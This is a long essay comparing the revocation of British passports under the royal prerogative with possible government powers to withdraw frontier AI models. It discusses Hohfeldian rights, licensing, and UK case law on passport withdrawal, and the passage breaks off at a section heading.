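# Should permission to deploy a frontier AI model be revocable in the way a British passport is?

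## Rights, privileges and licences, and what it means to deploy a model

A British Home Secretary can cancel a citizen's passport by letter. No Act of Parliament entitles anyone to a passport. Ministers issue, refuse and withdraw passports under the royal prerogative, a set of Crown powers that do not come from an Act of Parliament, and a 2013 ministerial policy sets out the grounds. Could a minister end the release of a frontier AI model in the same way? A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The United States came close to this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models and the public lost access to both.

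The passport model is attractive because it is fast. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, thought speed might be the most important quality in a frontier AI regulator because the technology changes so quickly. A minister with wide discretion can act within a day, but that discretion also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), imagines a president who holds back one company's model and approves one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Much of the dispute is about how quickly the government could still act if permission holders could demand reasons and a hearing.

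### Two meanings of "privilege"

People who defend ministerial control of passports often call the passport a privilege and not a right. Lawyers use "privilege" in two senses that are hard to reconcile.

In the more familiar sense, a privilege is a favour that the state may grant, refuse or take back. Oliver Wendell Holmes gave this sense its best-known American form in 1892, as a judge in Massachusetts, in the case of a policeman who had lost his job for breaking a rule against political activity. Holmes answered that the man might have a right to talk politics, but "he has no constitutional right to be a policeman." Mahoney and Karst (1986), in *Right–Privilege Distinction*, point out that a power to revoke something includes a power to attach conditions to it. They also find no basis for this sense of privilege in the text of the US Constitution, where the "privilege" of habeas corpus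 (the right to make the state justify a detention before a judge) is as secure as any right in the document.

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld gave the word "privilege" a different meaning in 1913. In his sense, a person has a privilege to do something when they have no duty not to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights* gives the example of picking up a shell on a beach. The walker has no duty to leave the shell alone, even though nobody has granted permission or done them a favour. Some later writers call this a liberty, which distinguishes it from a privilege that someone grants.

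Liberty is one of four basic relations in Hohfeld's scheme.

| Relation | Meaning | Passport | Model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | A has no duty not to act | A traveller breaks no duty by going abroad | A developer breaks no duty by releasing a model that no law forbids |
| Claim | B owes A a duty | An applicant would have a claim to a passport if a statute obliged the minister to issue one | A customer who has paid for a year's access has a claim to that access |
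| Power | A can change someone's legal position | The minister can cancel the passport | An authority with a power of revocation can put the developer under a duty to stop |
| Immunity | B cannot change A's legal position | A holder would be immune if no minister could cancel the passport | A developer is immune from an official whom no law empowers to stop the release |

In terms of the four relations, Holmes's kind of privilege has three parts: the holder has a liberty or a benefit, an official has the power to end it, and the holder has no immunity against that power. The liberty can exist without the power. A developer may be free to release a model even though no minister can take that freedom away, and making the release as revocable as a passport would mean adding that power. A liberty also does not oblige anyone to help, so a cloud company may refuse to host a model that its developer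 is free to publish.

A licence, meaning official permission to do something that is forbidden without it, also gives its holder a liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses driving and surgery as examples. Courts have disagreed about what else a licence gives its holder. In *Harding v. Board of Equalization*, Root (1911), writing for the Nebraska Supreme Court, described a liquor licence as a mere temporary permit that gave the seller no property right, and so no constitutional protection for one. The Supreme Court of North Carolina (1961), however, said that a licence to run a business or practise a profession is property that the state cannot take without due process (the notice, reasons and hearing that British lawyers call procedural fairness).

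A licence to sell alcohol can confer a legal right, as a licence to practise a profession can. In *Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden* (1989), the Swedish government argued that a restaurant's alcohol licence conferred no right because officials had such wide discretion over it. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that the licence conferred a right to sell alcohol, subject to the possibility of revocation. The European Convention on Human Rights, which the Court was applying, also binds Britain. The state can therefore keep a power to revoke a permission and still owe the holder a fair procedure when it uses that power.

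### Four kinds of control

Arguments about "licensing AI" tend to run together four different things a government might do.

A licence requirement makes an activity unlawful until an official permits it, so an applicant cannot lawfully proceed while waiting for an answer. In Smith's sketch of how this could work for AI, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another to release it to customers.

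Registration is much lighter than licensing. The developer tells an authority what it is doing, and the authority cannot refuse permission. The two are easy to mix up, and Smith's own description of a licensing system has developers register with a government body that then requires certain practices of them. Disclosure laws are closer to registration than to licensing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

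A stopping power leaves an activity lawful until an official intervenes, so if the activity is dangerous, any delay puts the public at risk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were seeking a power to block unsafe models, along with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal override of state AI laws.

When the state withdraws assistance, it stops supplying something, such as a job, a contract or a place in public housing, but it does not forbid anything. Cancelling a passport formally belongs in this group, because the state supplies the document and cancelling it does not by itself make travel a crime. In practice, airlines and foreign border officers ask for a passport, so for most people cancellation has nearly the same effect as a ban on travel abroad.

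American courts long gave the state more power over what it supplies than over what people do for themselves. Van Alstyne (1968), in *The Demise of the Right-Privilege Distinction in Constitutional Law*, shows how courts blurred that distinction. In 1954 the US Supreme Court upheld New York's suspension of the medical licence of a physician named Barsky, who had been convicted of contempt of Congress for refusing to hand certain papers to a House committee. Nobody had shown that the conviction bore on his competence as a doctor, but the Court called the practice of medicine a privilege granted by the state. Van Alstyne objects that Barsky had never been on the public payroll, so the state was forbidding him, under threat of prosecution, to do private work rather than withdrawing a favour.

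Deploying a frontier model looks much more like Barsky's practice than like the policeman's job, because a private company builds the model, largely with private money, and an order to take it down prohibits private work. Van Alstyne accepts that the state may regulate private work in the public interest, so it may still regulate models. But it has to show that the regulation is reasonable, which Holmes's policeman could not demand.

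Van Alstyne's second argument concerns the meaning of "right". Holmes had written that a legal right is only a prediction that public force will back the person who has it. On that definition, telling the policeman that he has no right to his job just means that no court will help him, and gives no reason why a court should not. Any argument that a developer deserves no hearing because deployment is a privilege risks the same circularity, because whether the developer deserves a hearing is what is in dispute.

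A passport is issued to a person, but permission to deploy AI could attach to a model, to a use of the model or to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should focus on large developers and put less weight on particular models. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base coverage on something like a company's annual spending on AI research. They take no position on licences, but the choice between models and companies also affects how much a revocation would remove. An authority can revoke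 one model's permission and leave the company's other products running, whereas revoking a company's permission, which is closer to a passport, could take every model it offers off the market at once.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Deploying a model means making it available to users outside the team that built it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026 and to the public later, and both releases count as deployment.

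The effect of an order depends on where the model runs. With a hosted model, the weights (the numerical parameters the model uses to compute replies) stay on servers that the provider controls. Users send requests to those servers and receive only the replies. The provider can refuse requests from one account, one country or everyone, so a government that can compel the provider can end access quickly. Cloud companies often resell the same model, so the order has to reach them too.

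Once a developer has published a model's weights, revoking permission to deploy it no longer stops people from using it. Smith gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download or modify. An order can stop the publisher from distributing the weights further, but it cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines, which will run without the publisher's help or knowledge. A government could make it a crime to use those copies, but it would then have to find the users one by one, many of them abroad.

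Control over deployment, including the power to revoke permission, also comes too late for some dangers. Smith's example is a model that a rival state steals from the poorly secured computing cluster where it was trained, before its developer has released anything.

Withdrawing a model usually affects others besides its developer. Businesses build products on hosted models and test them against one model's behaviour, and their customers may not know which model they are using. When the June 2026 order took effect, Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, complained that acting after deployment had created "uncertainty and disruption for customers everywhere." Transformer was a harsh critic of the order, but the disruption to customers matters even if the order was justified. A minister who cancels a passport has one holder to notify, whereas an authority that withdraws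 a popular model has to decide whether it owes fairness only to the developer or also to the people who rely on the model, most of whom it cannot identify.

### The default in the United States and Britain

In late 2026 an American developer still needed no general licence to release a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share frontier models with the government, but expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale, as Tech Policy Press noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The legal journal Just Security argued that the president could not have created a mandatory permit without a new Act of Congress or existing statutory authority.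 Existing statutes remained a possible route, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department turned to export controls.

In Britain, too, people may do what no law forbids, and no Act of Parliament requires a general licence to release an AI model. In Hohfeld's terms, developers in both countries have a liberty to deploy, and an immunity wherever no statute gives an official the power to stop them. Treating deployment as a revocable privilege would therefore change the law in both countries.

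The United States may be licensing frontier models in practice before its law provides for it. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, reaches much the same conclusion. Their case is plausible but rests on few events. The request did not legally bind OpenAI, although the company had seen the government force a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. The text of the framework might settle the matter, but the administration has kept it private. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner, who also wrote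 the Center's article, reported in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers.

### Five questions for each case

Passports, export controls and product rules differ in so many ways that it helps to put the same questions to all of them.

- Who issues the permission? A British passport has one obvious issuer, the authority whose grant makes it valid and whose withdrawal ends it. A model that a Californian company offers worldwide may have no issuer at all, or several governments that each want to be one.
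- On what grounds may the issuer refuse or withdraw it? A statute can list them, or leave them to a minister's view of the public interest.
- What process does the holder get? This covers notice, reasons and a hearing, whether they come before the decision or after it, and whether a court can then review what the official did.
- How long does the withdrawal last? A suspension stops a permission for a time and a revocation ends it, though a suspension with no end date can do the same damage.
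- Can anyone enforce it? An officer can seize a passport and a provider can switch off a hosted model, but nobody can call back weights that thousands of people have already copied.

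## How Britain issues, refuses and withdraws passports

A British passport is evidence of citizenship and does not create it, so someone whose passport is withdrawn is still British. The House of Commons Library's *Deprivation of British citizenship and withdrawal of passports* (2024) treats the loss of citizenship and the loss of a passport separately. Ministers remove citizenship under an Act of Parliament, and the person can usually appeal. They withdraw passports under the royal prerogative, and the person cannot appeal but can only request an internal review and ask a court whether the decision was lawful.

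### What a passport does

According to *Historic passport information* (2025), which HM Passport Office wrote for its own staff, the passport descends from the safe conduct, a note in which a king or queen asked others to let the bearer travel freely. Monarchs gave safe conducts to people of every nationality, but charged only their British subjects for them. Since 1794 a Secretary of State has granted every passport, and in 1858 passports became documents of national identity, issued only to UK nationals. The modern passport still contains a request from the Secretary of State that foreign authorities let the holder pass, which they are free to refuse.

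No law requires a British citizen to hold a passport, and a citizen without one keeps the right to live in Britain and return to it. Proving that right is harder without a passport. Under the Immigration Act 1971, a citizen arriving at the border is expected to show a British passport. The government fines airlines and ferry companies that bring in passengers without valid documents, and more than 40 other countries have similar laws, so carriers have good reason to turn such passengers away at check-in. A citizen may also need a passport to get help from a British embassy and, in some cases, to start a job or open a bank account.

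In the High Court case *MR, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (2017), government lawyers argued that cancelling a passport did not legally amount to a ban on travel. The judges were not persuaded. They adopted an earlier ruling that the government had openly set out to make foreign travel very hard for the man, whom the court called MR, and that cancelling his passport would plainly do so. Britain issues no national identity card that he could have shown instead.

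### The 2013 statement

Theresa May, then Home Secretary, set out the present policy in a written statement to Parliament on 25 April 2013 (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2013). She began by restating that there is "no entitlement to a passport" and that the decision belongs to the Home Secretary.

She then described how the system works for nearly everyone. The Home Secretary issues a passport when satisfied of the applicant's identity and British nationality, unless one of the listed reasons for refusal applies. Officials may make any checks they need to ensure that the applicant "is entitled to a British passport". That phrase conflicts with the statement's denial of any such entitlement, but it fairly describes the routine case.

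May listed four groups of people who could be refused a passport or lose one:

- children whose journey would break a court order, or go against the wishes of a parent or someone else with custody;
- people who are the subject of a British arrest warrant, or whom British police want on suspicion of a serious crime;
- people already under a restriction, such as bail conditions, a court order or a United Nations order that prevents them from travelling;
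- people whose possession of a passport the Home Secretary considers contrary to the public interest.

In the first three groups, the Home Secretary mostly acts on something that a court, the police or a parent has already done. The fourth depends on the minister's own judgement. May gave the examples of a person who has not repaid the state for bringing them home, and a person whose "past, present or proposed activities, actual or suspected" the Home Secretary believes are so undesirable that the person should not have a passport.

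That second example is very broad. The activities need not be criminal or involve travel, and suspicion can be enough, although the House of Commons Library adds the word "reasonably" before "suspected", based on a 2018 judgment. May said that ministers would mainly use the power to stop people going abroad, but she kept it available for cases in which travel was not a critical factor. Her example was a person who leaves to fight or train with terrorists and returns better able to attack Britain.

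She also accepted that a refusal or withdrawal must be "necessary and proportionate", and that the holder must be told of the decision and the reason for it. How much of the underlying information the holder sees depends on the case. She said ministers would use the public-interest ground "only sparingly".

HM Passport Office's *Royal Prerogative* (2022) instructs examiners to pass any case about undesirable activities to a policy team instead of deciding it themselves. The agency expects most of these cases to concern national security.

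### How the wording changed

Ministers had published their grounds for refusing or withdrawing passports long before 2013. Richard Luce, a Foreign Office minister, listed them in Hansard (1981), and Lord Williams of Mostyn, a Home Office minister, gave nearly the same list in Hansard (1998). The ground about undesirable activities changed most.

| | 1981 | 1998 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use | "very rare cases" | "very rare cases" | "only sparingly" |
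| Activities covered | Past or proposed | Past or proposed | Past, present or proposed, actual or suspected |
| Test | "so demonstrably undesirable" | "so demonstrably undesirable" | "believed by the Home Secretary to be so undesirable" |
| Who decides | The Foreign Secretary, personally | The Home Secretary, or the Foreign Secretary at overseas posts | The Home Secretary |
| Promised to the holder | Defined categories | Defined categories and review by the courts | Necessity, proportionality and a reason |

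The loss of "demonstrably" probably matters most, because a minister now has to believe that the activities are undesirable rather than be able to show it. The House of Commons Library also reports that the threshold has fallen over time. In 2013 passport holders did gain a promise of reasons and proportionality, which neither earlier answer had given. May made all these changes through a written statement to Parliament, which did not need a vote.

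Both earlier governments had declined to put the system into an Act. In 1981 Luce sympathised with the desire for a statutory right to a passport, but the government was not convinced that a change would be generally beneficial. In 1998 Lord Lester, a human rights lawyer, asked whether ministers would consider a statutory basis for issuing and withdrawing passports. Williams replied that they had no plans to change the system. He said the discretion was already "constrained as any statutory power might be", since the courts could review how ministers used it.

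### One withdrawal from start to finish

MR's case shows how the public-interest ground applies to an individual. He had lived in Britain since he was two. He accepted that he had been a spokesman for Muslims Against Crusades, an Islamist group the government later banned, and told the court he regretted it. In February 2014 he went to Turkey, by his own account to look into starting a confectionery business. Officials believed he had crossed into Syria and probably fought there. Bulgaria deported him that November on national security grounds.

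On 10 March 2015 officials sent the Home Secretary a written submission, with supporting material, recommending that she cancel MR's passport. The minister for immigration and security made the decision on her behalf. The judges do not mention any warning to MR or any chance for him to respond beforehand, though police had twice questioned him when he returned from trips abroad.

He was in Warsaw shortly before the decision reached him. On his return, police handed him a letter from the Passport Office dated 19 March. The stated reasons were that he was involved in terrorism-related activity, that he was likely to travel for more of it, and that Bulgaria had deported him. The agency reminded him that the passport was Crown property and asked him to give it to the officer. He could apply for another later, and the Home Office would judge that application on the circumstances at the time. The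 letter set no end date for the withdrawal.

MR's solicitors threatened court action in June, and the Home Office began an internal review. By the time it finished in July, officials had dropped one of the allegations they had made to the minister, that a trip to Prague was a "dry run" to test border security. This allegation did not fit their view that MR was planning to go to Syria. The head of a Home Office counter-terrorism unit still upheld the cancellation, without sending the case back to a minister.

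MR then asked the High Court to overturn both decisions. In July 2016, sixteen months after he lost his passport, the government gave him a summary of its case, called a "gist". The judges heard some of the evidence in a closed session with security-cleared lawyers called special advocates. They dismissed the claim on 10 March 2017, two years after officials made their recommendation. The judges considered Prague a very minor part of the case, saw no need for a minister to make the decision again, and accepted that there was no other reliable way to stop MR leaving the country.

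According to the government's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2024*, anyone who, like MR, has lost a passport on this ground may ask for a review at any time, and a new passport application triggers one automatically. Significant new information can also prompt officials to review the decision.

People who hold a passport because of an official mistake get much gentler treatment. HM Passport Office's *Withdrawing passports and passport facilities* (2024) mainly concerns people who turn out to have no claim to British nationality. Before sending a letter, staff must speak to the holder by phone, explain the error and apologise. The holder then has 28 days to send evidence. Staff must consider whether withdrawal would leave the person stateless, stranded or out of work. The holder can usually keep the passport while applying for citizenship.

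A person with no claim to British nationality may get a phone call and four weeks to answer, while a British citizen under suspicion gets a letter after the minister has decided. The obvious reason is that a suspect with advance notice could leave the country, but that does not explain why MR waited sixteen months for a summary of the case against him. The agency tells staff to give every holder enough information to challenge a withdrawal, a duty it takes from the 1988 *Everett* judgment.

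When a passport is wrongly withdrawn, HM Passport Office's policy is to reimburse only actual financial loss. In its guidance on the royal prerogative, it takes the view that it has no contract with applicants.

The Passport Office has reissued much of its guidance since then. In July 2025 it published a separate guide, *Refusing passport applications and passport facilities* (2025). In November it posted version 15.0 of its withdrawal guidance on the web page for *Withdrawing passports and passport facilities* (2022), and in January 2026 it updated *Cancelling British passports* (2025). The grounds have lasted longer than the guidance, and in December 2025 the government still quoted May's public-interest test as its policy.

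Withdrawing a passport is fairly simple to enforce because staff cancel the electronic record as well as the booklet. A person who refuses to hand over the booklet is left with an invalid document. The Home Office also asked Parliament for a power to take such documents away, which it described in the fact sheet *Power to seize invalid travel documents*.

### How often ministers use the power

Published totals range from 14 to 2,310, depending on the period and on what officials counted. The figures that go back furthest come from a Home Office answer to a freedom of information request, *The occasions the Royal Prerogative has been used to remove passports* (2014). It covers passports removed from British citizens on public-interest grounds between 1947 and 2005. The yearly figures add up to 16, with none between 1976 and 2005.

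Another Home Office answer, *Passports removed or refused using the Royal Prerogative* (2015), reports that ministers used the public-interest ground 14 times between April 2013 and June 2014, counting both refusals and withdrawals. It also reports that the state withdrew 2,310 passports under the prerogative between April 2013 and October 2014, but that total includes passports issued by mistake or obtained by fraud. Yearly figures collected by the House of Commons Library imply that at most 30 of the 2,310 were national security cases.

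The House of Commons Library, citing the Home Office, reports 97 withdrawals for national security reasons from 2013 to 2023. Its yearly table, which counts withdrawals and refusals together, adds up to 98. The Library notes the mismatch but does not explain it. Perhaps the table counts one person twice, once for having a passport withdrawn and once for being refused a new one. The government used the power three more times in 2024, and counted 100 people in total from 2013 to the end of that year.

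Most of those cases fall within a few years. The Library's table lists six in 2013, 24 in 2014 and 23 in 2015, when people were leaving Britain to join Islamic State in Syria. The number then fell almost every year and reached zero in 2023.

Many of these withdrawals did not last. From 2014 to 2018 the Home Office carried out 48 internal reviews, of which 13 succeeded. From 2019 to 2023 it carried out 40, of which 32 succeeded. In 2024 two of four reviews ended with the person getting passport facilities back. If each of these 47 successes involved a different person, nearly half of the 100 regained access to a passport. The Library warns against treating these figures as the success rate for people who ask for a review, because the Home Office can also start one itself. The figures also do not show whether people regained access because the original decision was wrong or because the danger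 had passed.

### Does restraint count as a safeguard?

Much of this works well. Applicants who prove their identity and British nationality can expect a passport, and the public can read the grounds for refusal. Ministers rarely use the widest ground. Withdrawal does not affect the holder's citizenship, so the Home Office can correct a mistake by issuing a new passport, although it cannot restore the lost years of travel. None of these features depends on the prerogative, so Parliament could write published grounds and an open invitation to reapply into a statute, for passports or for AI models.

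Withdrawals stay rare only if ministers choose to hold back, which is the system's weakness. The 2013 statement does not cap the number of withdrawals or limit how long they last. Ministers removed 16 passports on public-interest grounds in the 59 years to 2005, then withdrew or refused 24 for national security in 2014 alone. Parliament had not voted to widen the power in between, but ministers faced a new threat and had rewritten their own policy.

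Successive governments have answered by pointing to how ministers have used the power. Luce told the Commons in 1981 that it was "generally accepted" that ministers had not abused it, and Williams repeated the point in 1998. Later events give them some support, because the number of cases rose with the war in Syria and fell afterwards without a court or an Act of Parliament ordering ministers to stop. But when both men spoke, ministers used the power about once every few years at most, and under a stricter test than the present one.

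Parliament has put more safeguards on similar powers, several of which the *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2024* describes. A TPIM is a set of restrictions on a terrorism suspect that can include an electronic tag and a ban on holding travel documents. The Home Secretary needs the High Court's permission to impose one, except in urgent cases, and the suspect then automatically gets a court hearing. Police who seize a passport at a port can keep it for 14 days, or for up to 30 if a court agrees. A minister who cancels a passport under the prerogative needs no judge's permission and faces no time limit. MR's lawyers argued unsuccessfully that this let the government get round the protections in the TPIM law.

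Outsiders also cannot easily test the claim that ministers have not abused the power, because the Home Office reviews its own decisions and much of the evidence is secret. In 2014 the Home Affairs Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the department, recommended that the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation also examine passport withdrawals. Amber Rudd, then Home Secretary, rejected the idea in 2017, arguing that oversight of powers outside statute risked blurring the reviewer's remit. The lack of an Act of Parliament had thus become a reason for less scrutiny. A holder who wanted someone outside the government to overturn a withdrawal still had to go to court.

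## How British courts came to review passport decisions

Before the 1980s, a British citizen whose passport was withdrawn had little to gain from suing the minister. Judges would decide whether a prerogative power existed and how far it reached, but they rarely asked whether a minister had used it fairly until a dispute about trade unions changed their approach.

### The GCHQ case

In January 1984 the government told staff at GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency, that they could no longer belong to national trade unions. Margaret Thatcher had given the instruction as minister for the civil service, using a power that came from the prerogative, without consulting the unions. The unions applied for judicial review, in which a court checks whether an official decision was lawful, fair and rational.

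The case went up to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which ruled that November. Lawyers usually date the case to 1985, when it appeared in the law reports. Most of the judges agreed that a decision is not exempt from review merely because it was made under a prerogative power, and that whether courts can review it depends on its subject. Lord Roskill thought courts should stay out of treaties, the defence of the realm, honours and the dissolution of Parliament, among other things. Judges could, however, review decisions about the working conditions of civil servants.

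The unions lost anyway. The judges accepted that staff could normally have expected consultation, because the government had consulted them about earlier changes. But ministers feared that consultation would set off strikes at GCHQ, and the court would not overrule their judgment on national security. In the main passport cases about terrorism, judges have likewise heard the claim and then accepted the minister's view of the danger.

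### Everett

Ronald Everett, a British citizen living in Spain, applied to the British embassy for a new passport. Officials refused because there was a warrant for his arrest in Britain, and offered him only a document for the journey home. The Foreign Secretary was responsible for passports issued abroad at the time, so Everett took him to court. Everett won before a single judge, and the government appealed.

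The government argued that passports belonged with foreign affairs, which the judges in the GCHQ case had largely excluded from court review. The Court of Appeal disagreed in October 1988. According to *Regina v. Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (1991), a published report of the case, the court distinguished refusing a passport from making foreign policy. Lord Justice Taylor put passport decisions in the same class as immigration decisions, which courts already reviewed routinely. Refusing a passport is an administrative act that affects one person's freedom to travel.

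The first judge had thought that fairness required officials to ask an applicant whether he had anything to say before they refused him. Lord Justice O'Connor disagreed, holding that the minister could refuse first, so long as he gave the reason, told the applicant the offence and the date of the warrant, and offered to consider any exceptional grounds for issuing a passport anyway.

Officials had not given Everett those details when they refused him. By the time the appeal was heard, he had them and had put forward no exceptional grounds, so a fresh decision would have had the same result. The case digest *Orire-Banjo, Regina (on The Application of) v Secretary of State* says that the court could review the decision but refused Everett a remedy on the facts.

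Refusing a passport first and explaining afterwards makes sense when the reason is an arrest warrant, because the warrant either exists or it doesn't and the applicant can add little. It makes less sense when the reason is a suspicion about someone's plans, because that person may have an innocent explanation that officials have not thought of. The courts nevertheless extended Everett's rule to suspected terrorists.

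### The challenge under the terrorism Act

The most thorough legal challenge to the passport power came from two men known as XH and AI. The High Court set out the facts in *XH & AI, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State* (2016). The Home Secretary cancelled the passport of XH, a Londoner, in April 2014. The letter gave him little reason beyond the claim that he was involved in terrorism-related activity and was likely to travel for more of it. AI was 17 when the Home Secretary cancelled his passport in June 2015. His elder brother was fighting for Islamic State in Iraq, and police had arrested AI that April on suspicion of planning to go to Syria but took no further action.

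Both men argued that the Home Secretary no longer had the power she had used, because the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 already let her order a suspect to hand over a passport. They relied on a First World War case, *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920). The army had taken over a London hotel, and the government claimed a prerogative right to do so without compensating the owners. But Parliament had already passed legislation that covered taking property in wartime and provided for compensation. The House of Lords ruled that the government had to follow that legislation. When an Act covers everything the prerogative could be used to do, Lord Dunedin said, "it is the statute that rules." Otherwise ministers could avoid any limit Parliament set by using the older power instead.

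XH and AI had plenty of limits to point to. As the law stood in 2016, the two routes compared like this:

| | Travel restriction under the 2011 Act | Passport cancellation under the prerogative |
|---|---|---|
| What the Home Secretary must conclude | That the person probably is, or has been, involved in terrorism-related activity | That the person's activities, actual or suspected, make a passport contrary to the public interest |
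| Role of the court | Permission beforehand, except in urgent cases | Judicial review, if the holder sues |
| Length | One year, renewable once | No limit |
| Outside scrutiny | Reports to Parliament and an independent reviewer | None required |

The High Court found that the Act had not replaced the prerogative because the two powers were too different. Ministers also use the prerogative to issue passports and to refuse them to people with unpaid repatriation debts or outstanding warrants, and the Act covers none of this. A passport surrendered under the Act remains valid, whereas cancellation makes it void. The Act also lets the Home Secretary control where suspects sleep, how they use their money and whom they meet, and suspects who disobey can be prosecuted. The judges thought it natural for Parliament to put stronger safeguards on those harsher powers.

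They also doubted that Parliament would have used an Act meant to protect the public from terrorism to give up a well-known security power without mentioning it. If it had, they said, ministers would be helpless when a two-year restriction ran out on a suspect who was still as dangerous but had done nothing new.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because Parliament chose the two-year limit and the requirement of new activity, and may have meant suspects to go free of restrictions at that point unless prosecutors could charge them. XH and AI have more difficulty explaining why Parliament gave police a power in 2014 to seize passports that the Home Secretary had cancelled because of "undesirable" activities. The wording of that power was close to that of the 2013 policy, and creating it would have been odd if the power to cancel such passports had largely gone three years earlier.

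The Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court in February 2017, saying that losing the power would create "an obvious area of public risk and lack of security." But it rejected the government's argument that an Act displaces a prerogative power only if the two overlap precisely.

*Passports, the prerogative, and process rights* (Williams, 2017) criticises that judgment on two grounds. First, it argues that the judges should have asked not only whether the Act had removed the power, but also whether the Home Secretary was frustrating the Act by using a route without its protections. The Supreme Court had treated that as a separate question only days earlier. Second, it argues that the judges set too high a bar for finding that Parliament had removed the power by implication, given that individual liberty was at stake. Williams is a barrister at the chambers that represented the claimant AI,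 so this is partly the losing side's case. But the first point has force, because a minister who can always cancel a passport without going to a judge has little reason to use the Act, which involves one, just to stop someone travelling. The High Court thought it likely that ministers would never use the Act simply to take away a passport.

### Vague grounds and no hearing

AI also argued that the 2013 policy was too imprecise to count as law. The policy did not explain which activities were undesirable enough to justify cancelling a passport, how officials chose their cases, how long a cancellation lasted, or when ministers would use the prerogative rather than the Act. Nor did it provide for review by anyone outside the government.

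The High Court answered each complaint made by the claimant, known as AI. The policy gives travel for terrorism as an example, and that was what the claimant was accused of. Cancellation has no time limit because the holder can apply again at any time. No rule of law required an independent reviewer, and the holder could go to court, as the claimant had done. The first point is a good answer to the claimant, but it would not answer the same complaint from someone whose activities resemble none of the examples and who could not have guessed that a minister would object to them.

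XH complained that the government had cancelled his passport without first asking for his side. The Court of Appeal accepted the usual objection to advance notice, that a suspect might leave the country first. The European Union's fundamental rights agency (FRA) published extracts from the judgment on its page *United Kingdom / Court of Appeal, Civil Division / T3/2016/3471 & 3931*.

His barrister, Hugh Southey, proposed that the Home Secretary get round this by withdrawing the passport provisionally, hearing the holder, and only then making a final decision. The judges thought the prerogative allowed temporary withdrawal, but said it would restrict travel before a hearing just as cancellation does. They also said XH had in substance received what Southey wanted, because he could ask the Home Secretary to reconsider.

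The extracts do not cover one practical difference between provisional withdrawal and cancellation. A provisional withdrawal lapses or needs confirming, so the minister has to act. After a cancellation, the holder has to apply, complain or sue, and if he does nothing the cancellation lasts indefinitely.

### Arguing against secret evidence

A court can review a minister's reasons only if it can see them, and in terrorism cases much of the evidence comes from informants or intercepted messages. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the government can ask for a closed material procedure. If a judge declares the case suitable, the government may then show the court sensitive documents that the claimant and his own lawyers never see. Special advocates read those documents and argue for the claimant in the closed part of the hearing. Once they have read them, they generally need permission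 to discuss the case with him.

The claimant is supposed to receive the essence of the grounds against him, though not the evidence for them. In XH's case this took two years. A second letter in February 2015 mentioned propaganda videos and possible contacts in Syria. In May 2016, after the special advocates had met the government's lawyers, he got a fuller summary. It alleged that he had repeatedly said he wanted to go abroad and had given practical help to extremists in Syria. He objected that it still did not tell him when or where he had allegedly done these things. The special advocates, who had seen the undisclosed material, agreed that the government did not have to disclose more. According to the extracts published by FRA, they also accepted that they could not attack the substance of the decision as irrational or disproportionate.

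That concession makes the result in XH's case more convincing than the open evidence alone could. It also meant that the people arguing for XH who had seen the evidence had no further argument about whether the Home Secretary was right, and XH could not know why.

MR, the man deported from Bulgaria, fared no better with his gist of the government's case. The High Court printed it at the end of its open judgment; a second judgment is secret. MR learned from the gist that officials believed he had a close relationship with Anjem Choudary, a well-known extremist preacher. Officials also named five men from the same circle who had gone to Syria and alleged that he "may have" associated with them there. They did not disclose how they knew that he had crossed the border, so he could deny it but could not challenge the evidence.

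The gist also showed that the Home Secretary had not seen Bulgaria's grounds for deporting MR, although the deportation was one of the reasons in his letter.

A claimant who proves a mistake may still lose. Since April 2015, judges have normally had to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the result would not have been substantially different without the error. The judges in MR's case thought it almost certain that the result would have been the same without the abandoned allegation about Prague. When half the case is secret, the claimant cannot tell how much any one mistake mattered.

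A later High Court case, *AS, R (On the Application Of) v The Secretary of State* (2018), shows how much the undisclosed material can matter. In August 2015, police stopped a man at Dover with his wife and child. He said they were going to Berlin to see his wife's family. The Home Secretary cancelled his passport, and Liverpool City Council asked a family court to protect the child. In 2016 the police dropped their investigation. The council also withdrew its application, having concluded that the evidence did not show that the family had meant to go to Syria.

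The government reviewed the cancellation and kept it in place. The man argued that the government could not simply disregard the outcome in the family court, but Mr Justice Supperstone found that it had not done so. The family judge had been considering the child's welfare and had made no findings about the journey, and the Home Secretary had material that the family court never saw. That reasoning is sound, but it left the man unable to travel on a British passport even though the council had investigated the suspicion and dropped it.

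### Ordinary disputes about identity

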